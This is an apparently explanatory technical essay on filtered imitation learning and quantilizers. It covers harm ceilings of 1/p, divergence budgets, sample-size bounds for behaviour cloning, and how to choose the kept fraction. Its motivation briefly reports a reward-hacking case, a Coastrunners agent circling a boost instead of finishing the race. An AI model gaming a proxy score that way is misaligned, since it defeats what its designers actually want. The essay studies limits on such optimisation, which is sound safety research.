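# The sample-size cost of imitating only the best demonstrations

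## Imitating the top fraction of demonstrations, and what the fraction sets

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of people doing it, called demonstrations. A demonstration may be a single action, an answer to a question, or a whole episode such as a game or a conversation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did in a given situation. A model that predicts this accurately will copy the demonstrators' poor performances as well as their good ones.

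In filtered imitation, a developer collects N demonstrations and ranks them with a scorer, which is any rule or model that gives each demonstration a quality score. The developer then trains a model on only the top-scoring fraction p, a kept set of n = pN demonstrations. For example, suppose a company has recordings of 10,000 customer-support conversations, each rated afterwards by the customer. At p = 10%, the model trains on the 1,000 best-rated conversations.

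Training a system only to get the highest rating it can is risky, because scorers are wrong in places and a system that searches hard for a high score tends to find those places. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) gives the example of a learner in the boat-racing game Coastrunners that drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. People rarely race like that, so a system that has to stay close to human play is much less free to do it. Filtered imitation is a compromise between copying people and optimising a score, and p sets the balance between them.

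### The ideal version: a quantilizer

The theory concerns two probability distributions. The base distribution D is the distribution of human behaviour from which all N demonstrations come. The filtered distribution Q_p is the top fraction p of D, ranked by score and scaled up so that its probabilities add to one. For a behaviour a:

- Q_p(a) = D(a)/p if a scores above the cut-off;
- Q_p(a) = 0 if a scores below it;
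- behaviours exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability is left over.

An agent that acts by drawing at random from Q_p is a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on AI safety. Her quantilizer does not need a pile of recordings. As MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of her work, explains, D could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, and the agent ranks those actions by expected utility, its own estimate of how well each one would turn out. Carey's version replaces the weighted set with actual human demonstrations and the expected utility with a proxy reward, a rough stand-in for what the designer wants. (He writes q for the fraction, as much of the literature does.)

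At p = 1 nothing is filtered out, so Q_p equals D and the method is plain imitation. As p falls towards 0, Q_p shrinks to the single highest-scoring behaviour that people ever produce. A small p therefore approaches optimising the scorer, but only over behaviours that people produce.

The imitator is a model trained on the kept set to reproduce Q_p. The guarantees that follow are about Q_p, not the imitator.

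### How much more harm can filtering bring?

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, uses a heap of apples to illustrate why random choice is safe. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely fine, but someone who picks as selectively as possible may get the rotten apple every time if their criterion happens to favour it. A quantilizer is between these extremes. If it picks at random from the 100 best-looking of 10,000 apples, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1 in 100, however poorly looks predict rot.

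The general result takes two steps. The first is that no behaviour becomes more than 1/p times likelier under Q_p than it was under D:

Q_p(a) ≤ D(a)/p for every a.

Q_p(a) equals D(a)/p for behaviours that score above the cut-off and is zero for those below it. Behaviours that score at or above the cut-off have a total probability of at least p under D, so the remaining probability that Q_p assigns to a behaviour at the cut-off is also at most D(a)/p.

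Now let h(a) be the harm that behaviour a does, with h never negative, and let μ be the base harm rate, the expected harm when acting as the demonstrators do. Multiply the inequality by h(a) and add up over all behaviours:

expected harm under Q_p = Σ Q_p(a)·h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·h(a)/p = μ/p.

By MIRI's figures, the selection guarantee limits the expected cost of acting from the top 10% to at most 10 times that of acting from D, and the expected cost of acting from the top 1% to at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the scorer, so the same limits hold whether the scorer is excellent or actively perverse.

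The ceiling is a worst case, but not a far-fetched one. Suppose that in one support conversation in a thousand the agent falsely promises a refund, and that customers like the promise so much that these conversations all get the highest ratings. The harm rate is then 0.1% in the full set, 1% in the top 10%, 10% in the top 1%, and 100% in the top 0.1%. If ratings were unrelated to false promises, the rate would stay at 0.1% for every p, and if the scorer penalized them, the rate would be lower. A developer needs the guarantee only when unsure how ratings relate to false promises.

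The example also shows that the guarantee tells us nothing when p is too small. Let R be the largest harm possible in one episode. If p is at most μ/R, the ceiling μ/p is at least R, and harm could never exceed R anyway.

Taylor proved that no other mixture of copying and optimising gets a better expected score than Q_p for the same protection. If a strategy makes some behaviour more than 1/p times as likely as D does, a harm function that puts all the harm on that behaviour breaks the ceiling, so any strategy with the guarantee must keep the probability of each behaviour a at or below D(a)/p. Under that cap, the highest expected score comes from giving each behaviour as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the best-scoring, until the probability is used up, which is what Q_p does. Carey points out that the more common approach, maximising a weighted sum of a reward term and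 an imitation term, can settle on one fixed action in a continuous action space. D gives any single point in that space zero probability, so the possible loss is unbounded.

### Hidden losses and hidden gains

The proof requires h to be non-negative. Counts of injuries or false promises always are, but the requirement matters a good deal for a guarantee about overall performance, because the scorer can miss good things as well as bad ones.

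Carey works this case out. He splits true performance into the explicit reward, which the scorer sees, and an implicit reward, which it does not. He assumes that the demonstrators lose at most k on average from the implicit part, and that no behaviour has an implicit reward above some ceiling c. The expected implicit reward under Q_p is then at least

−k/p − c(1 − p)/p.

With c = 0 there are no hidden gains, and this reduces to the selection guarantee. The guarantee weakens quickly as c rises above zero. For p = 10% and k = 1, raising c from 0 to 5 lowers the guaranteed floor from −10 to −55. A simple case reaches that floor. Suppose nine tenths of human behaviour has a hidden gain of 5 and one tenth has a hidden loss of 55, so that the average is −1 and the demonstrators look fine. If the scorer ranks exactly that bad tenth highest, filtering removes all the hidden gains that had offset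 the hidden losses.

If hidden gains and hidden losses can both be of any size, Carey shows that no strategy except copying D exactly has any guarantee. If only hidden losses are limited, the better of plain imitation and plain optimisation has at least as good a guarantee as anything in between. So the theoretical case for filtering assumes a fairly specific kind of task, where the scorer errs mostly by overrating things. This assumption seems reasonable for a narrow job with a known way of going well, but much less reasonable for open-ended work. MIRI lists among the weaknesses of quantilizers situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

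The unit of behaviour that the scorer ranks must also be the unit over which harm accrues. Suppose a developer filters single actions at p = 10% and the system then takes twenty of them in a row. If the twenty choices are independent, the ratios multiply, and some sequences become 10^20 times likelier than under D. Harm from a single bad action still rises at most tenfold per action, but harm that requires a particular combination of actions has practically no upper limit. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem by treating a whole policy as one "action" and adding up reward over the whole episode.

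### The divergence budget, in nats and in bits

The distance between Q_p and D also has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, draw behaviours from Q_p, take the logarithm of Q_p(a)/D(a) for each, and average. When the cut-off falls cleanly, every behaviour that survives the filter has the same ratio, 1/p, so the average is simply

divergence of Q_p from D = log(1/p).

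(If the cut-off splits a group of tied behaviours, the figure comes out slightly lower.) This quantity is the divergence budget.

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove a stronger result about the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that runs from ones that average over the ratios to one that depends only on the largest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the member of order 1, and the member of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. These generally differ. But when a distribution is formed by restricting another to an event, as a clean cut-off does, every member of the family, from the average case to the worst case, equals minus the logarithm of the event's probability.

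That coincidence is special to filtering, and the harm bound depends on it. An agent could act like D nine times in ten, and otherwise take one particular action that people take once in 10^15 opportunities. Its divergence from D would be about 3.1 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), less than the 4.6 nats of a filter at p = 1%, but that action would be about 10^14 times more likely than under D. The harm bound therefore needs the cap on every single ratio, because a small Kullback–Leibler divergence alone doesn't usefully limit harm.

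With base-two logarithms, the budget is in bits, which makes it easier to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how strongly a process steers towards what it prefers by dividing the number of all possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved, then taking the base-two logarithm. An outcome in the best 1/1024 counts as at least ten bits. By this measure, every draw from Q_p has at least log2(1/p) bits of selection behind it, with D as the baseline for no steering. Each extra bit halves the kept fraction, which doubles the ceiling on harm and halves the number of demonstrations left to learn from.

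Ten bits of selection is a small gain for a bound that lets harm rise as much as a thousandfold. The discussion post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a similar point about quantilizing the output of a generative model, a model that produces text or other data resembling its training data. It argues that the selection uses a lot of resources to add few bits, and that a bigger model with longer training would probably gain more capability. Selecting at the moment of use requires generating and scoring about 1/p candidates for each one accepted. Filtered imitation selects only once, before training, but it needs more demonstrations because it trains only on the best ones.

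A stricter filter gives a weaker guarantee, even though it sounds more cautious, because a smaller p means a larger divergence from ordinary human behaviour. Carey gives an extreme example in a short note on language models. A model that continues a prompt with human-like text acts as a quantilizer whose fraction is the probability that a human would have written that prompt. For a prompt of any length, this probability is minute, so the guarantee is very weak. If one human text in a billion begins with the prompt, restricting the distribution to those texts creates a divergence of about 30 bits, and harm could be a billion times more common among them than in human writing overall.

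The table below gives the numbers for N = 10,000 demonstrations. The last column shows the ceiling μ/p for the support company, where μ is 0.1%.

| Kept fraction p | Demonstrations left, n | Most that harm can multiply, 1/p | log(1/p) in nats | log2(1/p) in bits | Highest possible rate of false promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 2.30 | 3.3 | 1% |
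| 1% | 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 6.6 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 10.0 | 100% |

Tightening the filter from the top 10% of demonstrations to the top 0.1% cuts the training set from 1,000 conversations to ten and multiplies the upper bound on harm by a hundred. The divergence only triples, so the divergence columns understate both effects.

Having only those ten conversations is a problem because an imitator only approximates Q_p. It learns from n draws and has to infer the rest of the distribution, and where it infers wrongly it may even do things that no demonstrator would. Carey, who trained such imitators on human game play, says explicitly that the theorem applies to Q_p itself and that a trained system may do worse than the guarantee. The developer also has only a sample from D, not D itself. We therefore need to know how far from Q_p an imitator can land after learning from n examples,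 and whether that error can grow large enough, as p shrinks, to outweigh the guarantee.

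## How imitation error grows as the training set shrinks

Estimation error is the distance between the trained imitator and Q_p that arises from training on only n demonstrations. We measure it below using total variation distance and Hellinger distance, which both quantify how far apart two probability distributions are.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

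TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no behaviour in common. If Q_p leaves 70% of customers satisfied and the imitator is at a distance of 0.05 from Q_p, the imitator satisfies between 65% and 75% of them. The same limit applies to the mean of any function with values between 0 and 1, which is why *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) uses total variation.

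The Hellinger distance H compares the square roots of probabilities:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

The squared distance lies between 0 and 2, though some papers halve the sum, which changes the constants in their results. H is never smaller than the total variation distance, so any upper limit on H also limits total variation. But H is much more sensitive than total variation to differences in rare behaviour. If Q_p never contains a false promise and the imitator makes one 1% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.01 and H is 0.1. If the rates are 50% and 51% instead, the total variation distance is still 0.01, but H is only 0.01.

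### One situation and K possible replies

Suppose that there is only one situation, such as a customer asking for a refund, and that the agent has K possible replies. The simplest imitator gives each reply as often as it occurs in the kept set. If a reply has probability q under Q_p, its frequency among n independent demonstrations has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n), and the average absolute error can't be larger than that. Adding up over the replies and halving gives

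expected TV ≤ ½ Σ √(q(1 − q)/n) ≤ ½ √((K − 1)/n).

The second inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it becomes an equality when all K replies are equally likely, which is the hardest case. (*Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) gives the slightly looser form with K in place of K − 1.)

| Kept demonstrations n | Limit with 2 replies | Limit with 10 replies | Limit with 100 replies |
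|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.47 | none below 1 |

The empty corner of the table reflects a real limit on imitation from so few demonstrations. Ten demonstrations can include at most ten of the hundred replies, so if all the replies are equally likely, the imitator's distance from Q_p is at least 0.9.

These limits apply to the average over all the kept sets a developer might have drawn, and a single set can be worse. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) uses a result by Berend and Kontorovich that the distance exceeds ½√(K/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For ten replies and a hundred demonstrations, the distance has at most a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 0.28.

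### The general bound

A real system meets thousands of situations, most of them only once, so it cannot count how often each action occurs in each situation and has to generalise. The theory represents this with a class of policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Log-loss behaviour cloning picks the policy in the class that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Developers train language models on the same objective.

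Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a guarantee for a finite class that contains the target. With probability at least 1 − δ,

H²(imitator, Q_p) ≤ 2L/n, where L = log(number of policies/δ).

The two distributions here are over whole episodes, and n counts episodes.

This bound has a short proof. Suppose a wrong policy is at squared distance h² from Q_p. For a demonstration drawn from Q_p, the ratio of its probability under the wrong policy to its probability under Q_p has a square root that averages 1 − h²/2. The product of these square roots over n independent demonstrations averages (1 − h²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). Training picks the wrong policy over Q_p only if the product reaches 1. Because the product is never negative, the probability of this is at most its average, and so at most e^(−nh²/2). When h² is above 2L/n, that probability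 is below δ divided by the number of policies. Summed over all policies this far from Q_p, these probabilities are at most δ, so the chance that training picks any of them is also at most δ.

With a million policies and δ = 5%, L is about 16.8. The bound on H is then 0.18 for 1,000 demonstrations and 0.58 for 100. For ten demonstrations it is 1.8, above the largest possible value of H (about 1.41), so it doesn't rule out any value.

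Since n = pN, we can write the bound in terms of the kept fraction:

H² ≤ 2L/(pN), and so H ≤ √(2L/(pN)).

The squared distance therefore scales as 1/p, and the distance as 1/√p. Halving p multiplies the limit on H by 1.41, and cutting p tenfold multiplies it by 3.2. A developer who wants to halve p without losing accuracy has to collect twice as many demonstrations.

The scaling is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so L is about 11 million and the bound is uninformative for any n below that, yet networks clearly learn from much less data. Many of those settings behave almost identically, so L is better treated as a measure of how complicated the class really is. For one family of linear models with d parameters, Foster and colleagues get a squared distance of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.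 The right value of L depends mostly on the model and the task, and the developer's bound divides it by pN.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee in terms of quality. For any score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average is at most H below the target's. This bound is useful for ordinary performance but much less so for rare harms, because when H is 0.18 the imitator can have a harm rate of about 3% even if Q_p's is zero.

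### Do errors compound over an episode?

The older theory gave a much worse bound for long episodes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the shortfall of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the episode's length. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations demonstrators encounter, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that after one mistake the policy may face situations no demonstrator reached, where its training doesn't help, so it makes more mistakes.

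In a support conversation with 20 replies and a 1% error rate, we would expect 0.2 mistakes if errors didn't affect one another. If every reply after the first mistake is also wrong, we would expect about 2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this second case to explain the quadratic growth. The upper bound, T²ε, is 20² × 0.01 = 4.

Foster and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they measure the probability that the imitator and the demonstrator act differently at any point in the episode. The older analysis guarantees an average error per step of order L/n, which still allows the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode to be T times larger. For demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that log-loss training keeps this chance at order L/n, however long the episode is. The imitator's expected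 score is then below the demonstrator's by at most 4H² times the range of the total score. If each step is worth up to one point, the range is T, and this bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This result requires that the policy class contain the target and that L not grow with the length of the episode. The second condition holds when the same network chooses the action at every step, as in a language model. If each step has a separate rule, L grows in proportion to T and the quadratic growth returns. Many of the examples that made behaviour cloning look hopeless for long tasks use a separate rule for each step.

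The favourable rate also requires a predictable demonstrator, and kept sets rarely come from one. Different people act differently in the same situation, and so does one person on different days. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary, the loss in score shrinks only as 1/√n in the worst case. This slower rate applies to most filtered imitation of human behaviour, so the score lost to estimation error grows as 1/√p, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

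Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained neural networks as experts, recorded them, and trained new networks of the same design on the recordings. The imitator's shortfall did not grow noticeably with episode length for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task that required closing open brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complicated expert, which means a larger L.

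In those experiments the imitator could in principle copy its expert exactly, because the two networks had the same design. This isn't guaranteed with human demonstrators. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the target is outside the class of policies the imitator can represent, the error can again grow with the episode length T. If the best policy in the class is at squared distance e² from the target, log-loss training can end up at a squared distance of order e²T, and so can any other method that adds up losses step by step. Methods that avoid this exist, but they are computationally impractical.

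Xu, Yuan and Zhan (*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, 2026) argue that this growth comes from the choice of distance. If error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the error from an imperfect model class no longer grows with T, but the estimation error grows in proportion to T/n. They count this as an improvement because more data reduces estimation error, but it is much less of an improvement for a developer who is discarding data. At p = 1%, the part of the error that grows with length is a hundred times larger than it would be with the full set, if the selected demonstrations and the full set are equally complicated to learn.

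One established remedy for compounding errors is to let the imitator act and have an expert correct it, as in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger algorithm. Filtered imitation uses old recordings, so applying this remedy would require going back to the demonstrators. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) find that recordings alone can be as good as interaction for one version of the problem, but only if each recorded action comes with the probability the teacher gave it. That probability is available from an AI teacher but not from a human support agent.

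The problem is worse for robots and other systems with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can compound exponentially with the length of the episode when the controlled system may be unstable, and that longer demonstrations don't help. This is consistent with the findings of Foster and colleagues. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) explains that log loss can't solve the problem of cloning a deterministic expert in a continuous space, because the imitator will almost never choose exactly the same action as the expert.

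### Are the best demonstrations easier or harder to learn?

The analysis so far covers only p's effect on n. But p also changes what the imitator has to learn, which can raise or lower the error.

Good performances may be more alike than ordinary ones. For example, there might be one standard way to handle a refund request well and many ways to handle it badly. The first inequality for the K-reply case depends on how spread out the probabilities are, and *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives a similar result for distributions with any number of outcomes. Suppose ordinary agents use ten replies equally often, while the top tenth give one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The limit on the expected distance is 0.047 with 1,000 demonstrations of ordinary behaviour and 0.059 with only the best 100, so the greater similarity of the best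 demonstrations offsets most of the increase that discarding the other 900 would otherwise cause.

Filtering can also remove slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study experts who slip with probability η at each step, and ask how many recordings a learner needs to match what the expert would do without slips. In the worst case, slips multiply this number by about (1 − η)^−(T+2), even if the learner knows how often and in what way the expert slips. At η = 5%, this factor is about 3 for a 20-step episode and 32,000 for a 200-step one. At η = 2%, the 200-step factor falls to about 60. By this estimate, lowering the slip rate from 5% to 2% in a 200-step task would justify discarding more than 99% of the data. I wouldn't rely on that figure, because it comes from a worst case and a more ambitious goal than reproducing Q_p, slips included. But it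 does show that the number of demonstrations can be a poor guide to how much the imitator can learn from them. In one of their experiments, a small model had to learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert that erred at each step with probability 20%. Log-loss cloning learned nothing even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

On the other hand, the best performances may be subtler. An outstanding agent may notice from a customer's phrasing that the complaint isn't really about the refund. If the model can't represent that distinction, Q_p is outside its class and the 2L/n bound no longer applies. Filtering by outcome can also put Q_p outside the class. Some conversations get high ratings because the customer was easygoing, and a policy for writing replies can't control the next customer's temperament. No imitator can then reproduce the distribution of kept episodes,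 however many it trains on.

Imitation error can also arise because the best demonstrators use different strategies. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of robot learning, treats averaging distinct strategies as a separate source of error from fitting the recorded actions badly. If half the best drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts a single average action will drive into it. A model that predicts a distribution of actions can avoid this, but it needs enough examples of each strategy, and the n demonstrations kept are split among the strategies. They are also split among the situations that a task involves. For tasks with a finite number of situations, *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives an error of order (number of situations × episode length)/(number of recorded steps).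 If all episodes are equally long, this is the number of situations divided by n. In the worst case, all of this error comes from situations missing from the data.

All these bounds also assume that the n demonstrations are independent, but demonstrations by the same person are not. Suppose the best 1,000 conversations come from five agents with 200 each, and the use of a given reply has a correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same agent. The standard formula for clustered samples divides n by 1 + 199 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent conversations. More recordings of the same five agents could never raise this above 50. Filtering tends to make the problem worse, because the top-rated conversations come disproportionately from the top-rated agents. The correlation is a problem if the developer wants to learn how good agents behave in general, but not if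 the aim is only to copy those five people.

Counting individual replies instead of conversations doesn't improve the error guarantee either. Foster and colleagues point out that the guarantee for standard cloning doesn't improve with longer episodes, because the steps within an episode depend on one another.

### The cut-off is also an estimate

The developer doesn't know the cut-off score for the top 1% of human behaviour, so they keep the best 1% of their sample and hope that the sample's cut-off is close to the true one.

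When the developer keeps a fixed number n of the top demonstrations, the cut-off score varies from sample to sample. The true share of D above the cut-off, p̂, therefore varies by about 1/√n in relative terms (a little less if p is large). This is about 10% when n = 100, 32% when n = 10, and 50% when n = 4. The variation comes from the same randomness that, if the developer had fixed the score in advance, would make the number of demonstrations above it vary by about √n around its average of n.

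A "top 1%" filter with four kept demonstrations could easily select the top 0.5% or the top 1.5% of human behaviour. At 0.5%, the real divergence budget is 0.69 nats larger than the nominal log(1/p), and the ceiling on harm is twice as high. With a hundred kept demonstrations, a typical error changes the budget by only 0.1 nats out of 4.6. So log(1/p) is always a nominal figure, but it is seriously misleading only when n is very small.

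The selection guarantee's nominal ceiling is still right on average. If we place the cut-off at the best rejected score and no two scores tie, 1/p̂ averages exactly N/n over repeated collections of data. But any single developer has only one collection, and its 1/p̂ may be higher than N/n.

The 2L/n bound also still holds, but for a different target. Given the cut-off, the demonstrations above it are independent draws from the part of D above that score, so the imitator learns the top p̂ of human behaviour instead of the top p. The total variation distance between those two distributions is one minus the smaller share divided by the larger, so a 10% error in the share adds about 0.1. That is not much below the 0.15 limit for learning ten replies from a hundred examples. Having few demonstrators makes the cut-off noisier still, because one outstanding agent who happens to be recorded can raise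 it for everyone else.

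## Choosing the fraction: score gained against error added

A smaller fraction p gives the imitator better behaviour to copy but fewer examples to learn from. A developer who cares only about performance should choose the p that maximizes the gain in score minus the loss from estimation error. Under two simplifying assumptions, this p is easy to calculate and depends heavily on the amount of data.

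### What a stricter filter gains

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from the average. Let t be the cut-off, p the share of scores above it, and φ the normal density. The average score above the cut-off is the integral of x·φ(x) from t upwards, divided by p. The derivative of φ(x) is −x·φ(x), so the integral is simply φ(t), and

average score of the top fraction p = φ(t)/p.

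Plant and animal breeders use this quantity, which they call selection intensity, to predict how much breeding only from the best individuals will improve the next generation. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* gives the formula, and Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, a reference table for breeders, lists its values. The top 50% average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, the top 10% 1.76, the top 1% 2.67 and the top 0.1% 3.37.

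Under the 2L/n bound, the limit on estimation error grows as 1/√p. At the same four fractions, it is 1.4, 3.2, 10 and 32 times its value with all N demonstrations. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore adds 0.70 standard deviations of score but more than triples the limit on error.

A cleverer way of favouring good behaviour wouldn't raise the average score much more than filtering does. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if scores have tails no fatter than a normal distribution's, no policy at Kullback–Leibler divergence d from the base distribution can raise the average score by more than √(2d) standard deviations. At p = 1% the divergence is 4.6 nats, so the limit is 3.03 standard deviations, and filtering already achieves 2.67.

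### A worked example

The second assumption is that estimation error lowers the imitator's average score by 5/√(pN) standard deviations. Training on 100 demonstrations would then lower the score by half a standard deviation, and training on 2,500 would lower it by a tenth. The 5 is invented, so this illustration is not a recommendation for any real task.

| Kept fraction p | Average score of the top fraction | Error multiplier 1/√p | Net score, N = 1,000 | Net score, N = 10,000 |
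|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 3.2 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 4% | 2.15 | 5 | **1.36** | 1.90 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10 | 1.08 | 2.17 |
| 0.6% | 2.83 | 12.9 | 0.79 | **2.19** |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 32 | −1.63 | 1.79 |

The best p is near 4% with 1,000 demonstrations and near 0.6% with 10,000. Discarding the worst 1% of a kept set raises the average score by 1% of the gap between the average kept score and the cut-off. It also raises the penalty by about half a per cent of its value, because the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of n. These changes balance when the penalty is twice the gap. At p = 4%, the cut-off is 1.75 and the average is 2.15, so the gap is 0.40, and the penalty is 0.79. At p = 0.6%, the gap is 0.32 and the penalty is 0.65.

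The gap shrinks very slowly as the filter tightens, so the best number of demonstrations to keep grows much more slowly than the dataset. It is about 40 out of 1,000 and about 60 out of 10,000, so the best fraction falls from about 4% to about 0.6%.

The best p depends on the invented constant only through its square divided by N, so a task with a constant of 10 rather than 5 needs four times as much data to justify the same filter. Real tasks seem to differ at least this much. In robot experiments, *CUPID* (2025) found that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for one task, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on another. In StarCraft II, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) found that cloning fewer, better episodes gave worse results than cloning all of them.

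The formula also assumes that rejected demonstrations would teach the imitator nothing, which understates their value, at least for robots. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate that adding 40 demonstrations by inexperienced operators to 40 by experienced ones helps about as much as adding 18 more by experienced ones. Counting the value lost by rejecting demonstrations favours a larger p than the table does.

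### More data, weaker guarantee

In the example, a developer who tunes p for score gets a weaker selection guarantee after collecting ten times as much data. The divergence budget log(1/p) rises from about 3.2 to 5.1 nats, and the ceiling on harm rises from 25 to 167 times the base harm rate. For the support company, whose base rate is 0.1%, the highest possible rate of false promises rises from 2.5% to 16.7%. With 100,000 conversations, the best p for score would be about 0.085%, which puts the ceiling above 100%, so the guarantee would rule out nothing.

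The developer could instead keep p at 4% when N goes from 1,000 to 10,000. The net score would then rise from 1.36 to 1.90, about two thirds of the improvement available from the extra data, and the ceiling on harm would stay at 25. Getting the remaining 0.28 standard deviations would mean accepting a ceiling almost seven times as high.

Smaller increases in p lower the net score even less, because the score is nearly flat around its peak. With 10,000 demonstrations, doubling p from 0.6% to 1.2% lowers the net score by 0.04 and halves the ceiling. A developer who tunes p by trying several values would struggle to detect a difference of 0.04, so it makes sense to choose the largest p whose performance is close to the best.

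### Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning

*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice of fraction as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the shortfall that would remain with unlimited data, because the imitator copies mediocre behaviour along with good behaviour. Variance is how much the result depends on which demonstrations happened to be in the dataset. A stricter filter lowers the bias but raises the variance.

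Their method, QFIL, filters single actions by their estimated value, meaning the total future reward to expect if the demonstrator takes that action and then carries on as usual. It first trains one network to imitate all the recorded behaviour and another to estimate action values. For each recorded situation it draws 100 actions from the imitation network, estimates the value of each, and finds the cut-off that separates the top fraction p from the rest. If the recorded action's estimated value is above this cut-off, the action goes into the kept set. The final policy then learns from the kept set by ordinary behaviour cloning. (Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the filter by its quantile τ, which equals 1 − p, so τ = 0.9 keeps about a tenth of the data.)

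QFIL sets a separate cut-off for each situation, comparing a reply only with other replies that agents might give to the same customer at the same point. Easygoing customers therefore don't distort the filter as they do when it ranks whole conversations. But because QFIL filters single actions, the 1/p ceiling doesn't cover harm that takes several actions to cause.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the final policy improves on the demonstrators. In terms of p, it holds with high probability that

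(1 − γ) × improvement ≥ gain − 2·[ √(ε_Q/p) + Q_max·ε_π(pN)/p + (γ·A_max/(1 − γ))·(1 − p + ε_π(pN)) ].

The discount factor γ multiplies the weight of a reward once for each further step into the future. The gain is the rise in average estimated value from choosing among the kept actions instead of all of them. ε_Q is the mean squared error of the value estimates over ordinary behaviour, and ε_π(n) is the average total variation distance that remains after learning a policy from n examples. Q_max is the highest true value of any action, and A_max is the largest amount by which any action's value exceeds the demonstrators' average in the same situation.

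The theorem assumes that both errors have known limits and that the filter finds the exact cut-off in every situation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is stronger, and conjecture that an approximate cut-off would be enough. The theorem covers a single round of improvement, using values estimated for the demonstrators' own behaviour.

The first error term, √(ε_Q/p), comes from the scorer. If the squared scoring error averages ε_Q over ordinary behaviour, it averages at most ε_Q/p over the kept part, by the selection guarantee with squared error in place of harm. Unlike the imitation error, this term shrinks with more demonstrations only if they also improve the scorer.

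The second term is the imitation error. If ε_π(n) falls as 1/√n, this term grows as 1/p^(3/2), so tightening the filter from 10% to 1% multiplies it by 32. In the worked example, the same change would multiply it by only 3.2. The theorem's assumptions don't require the extra factor of 1/p, which the proof introduces to correct for a possible difference between the situations in the kept set and those in the full dataset. If the filter keeps exactly the share p in every situation, the mix of situations doesn't change, and the term grows only as 1/√p.

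The last term covers the new situations that the improved policy gets into, where the demonstrators' values are a poor guide. This term makes the theorem uninformative for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for simulated robots, the term is at least 198 × (1 − p) × A_max. The gain, after subtracting the scorer's error, can't be more than A_max. So for any filter that discards more than about 0.5% of the data, the theorem can't guarantee that the policy is as good as the demonstrators. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider the bound to greatly overstate this effect. In a one-step task, γ is zero and the term disappears, which leaves a gain minus two errors that grow as 1/√p.

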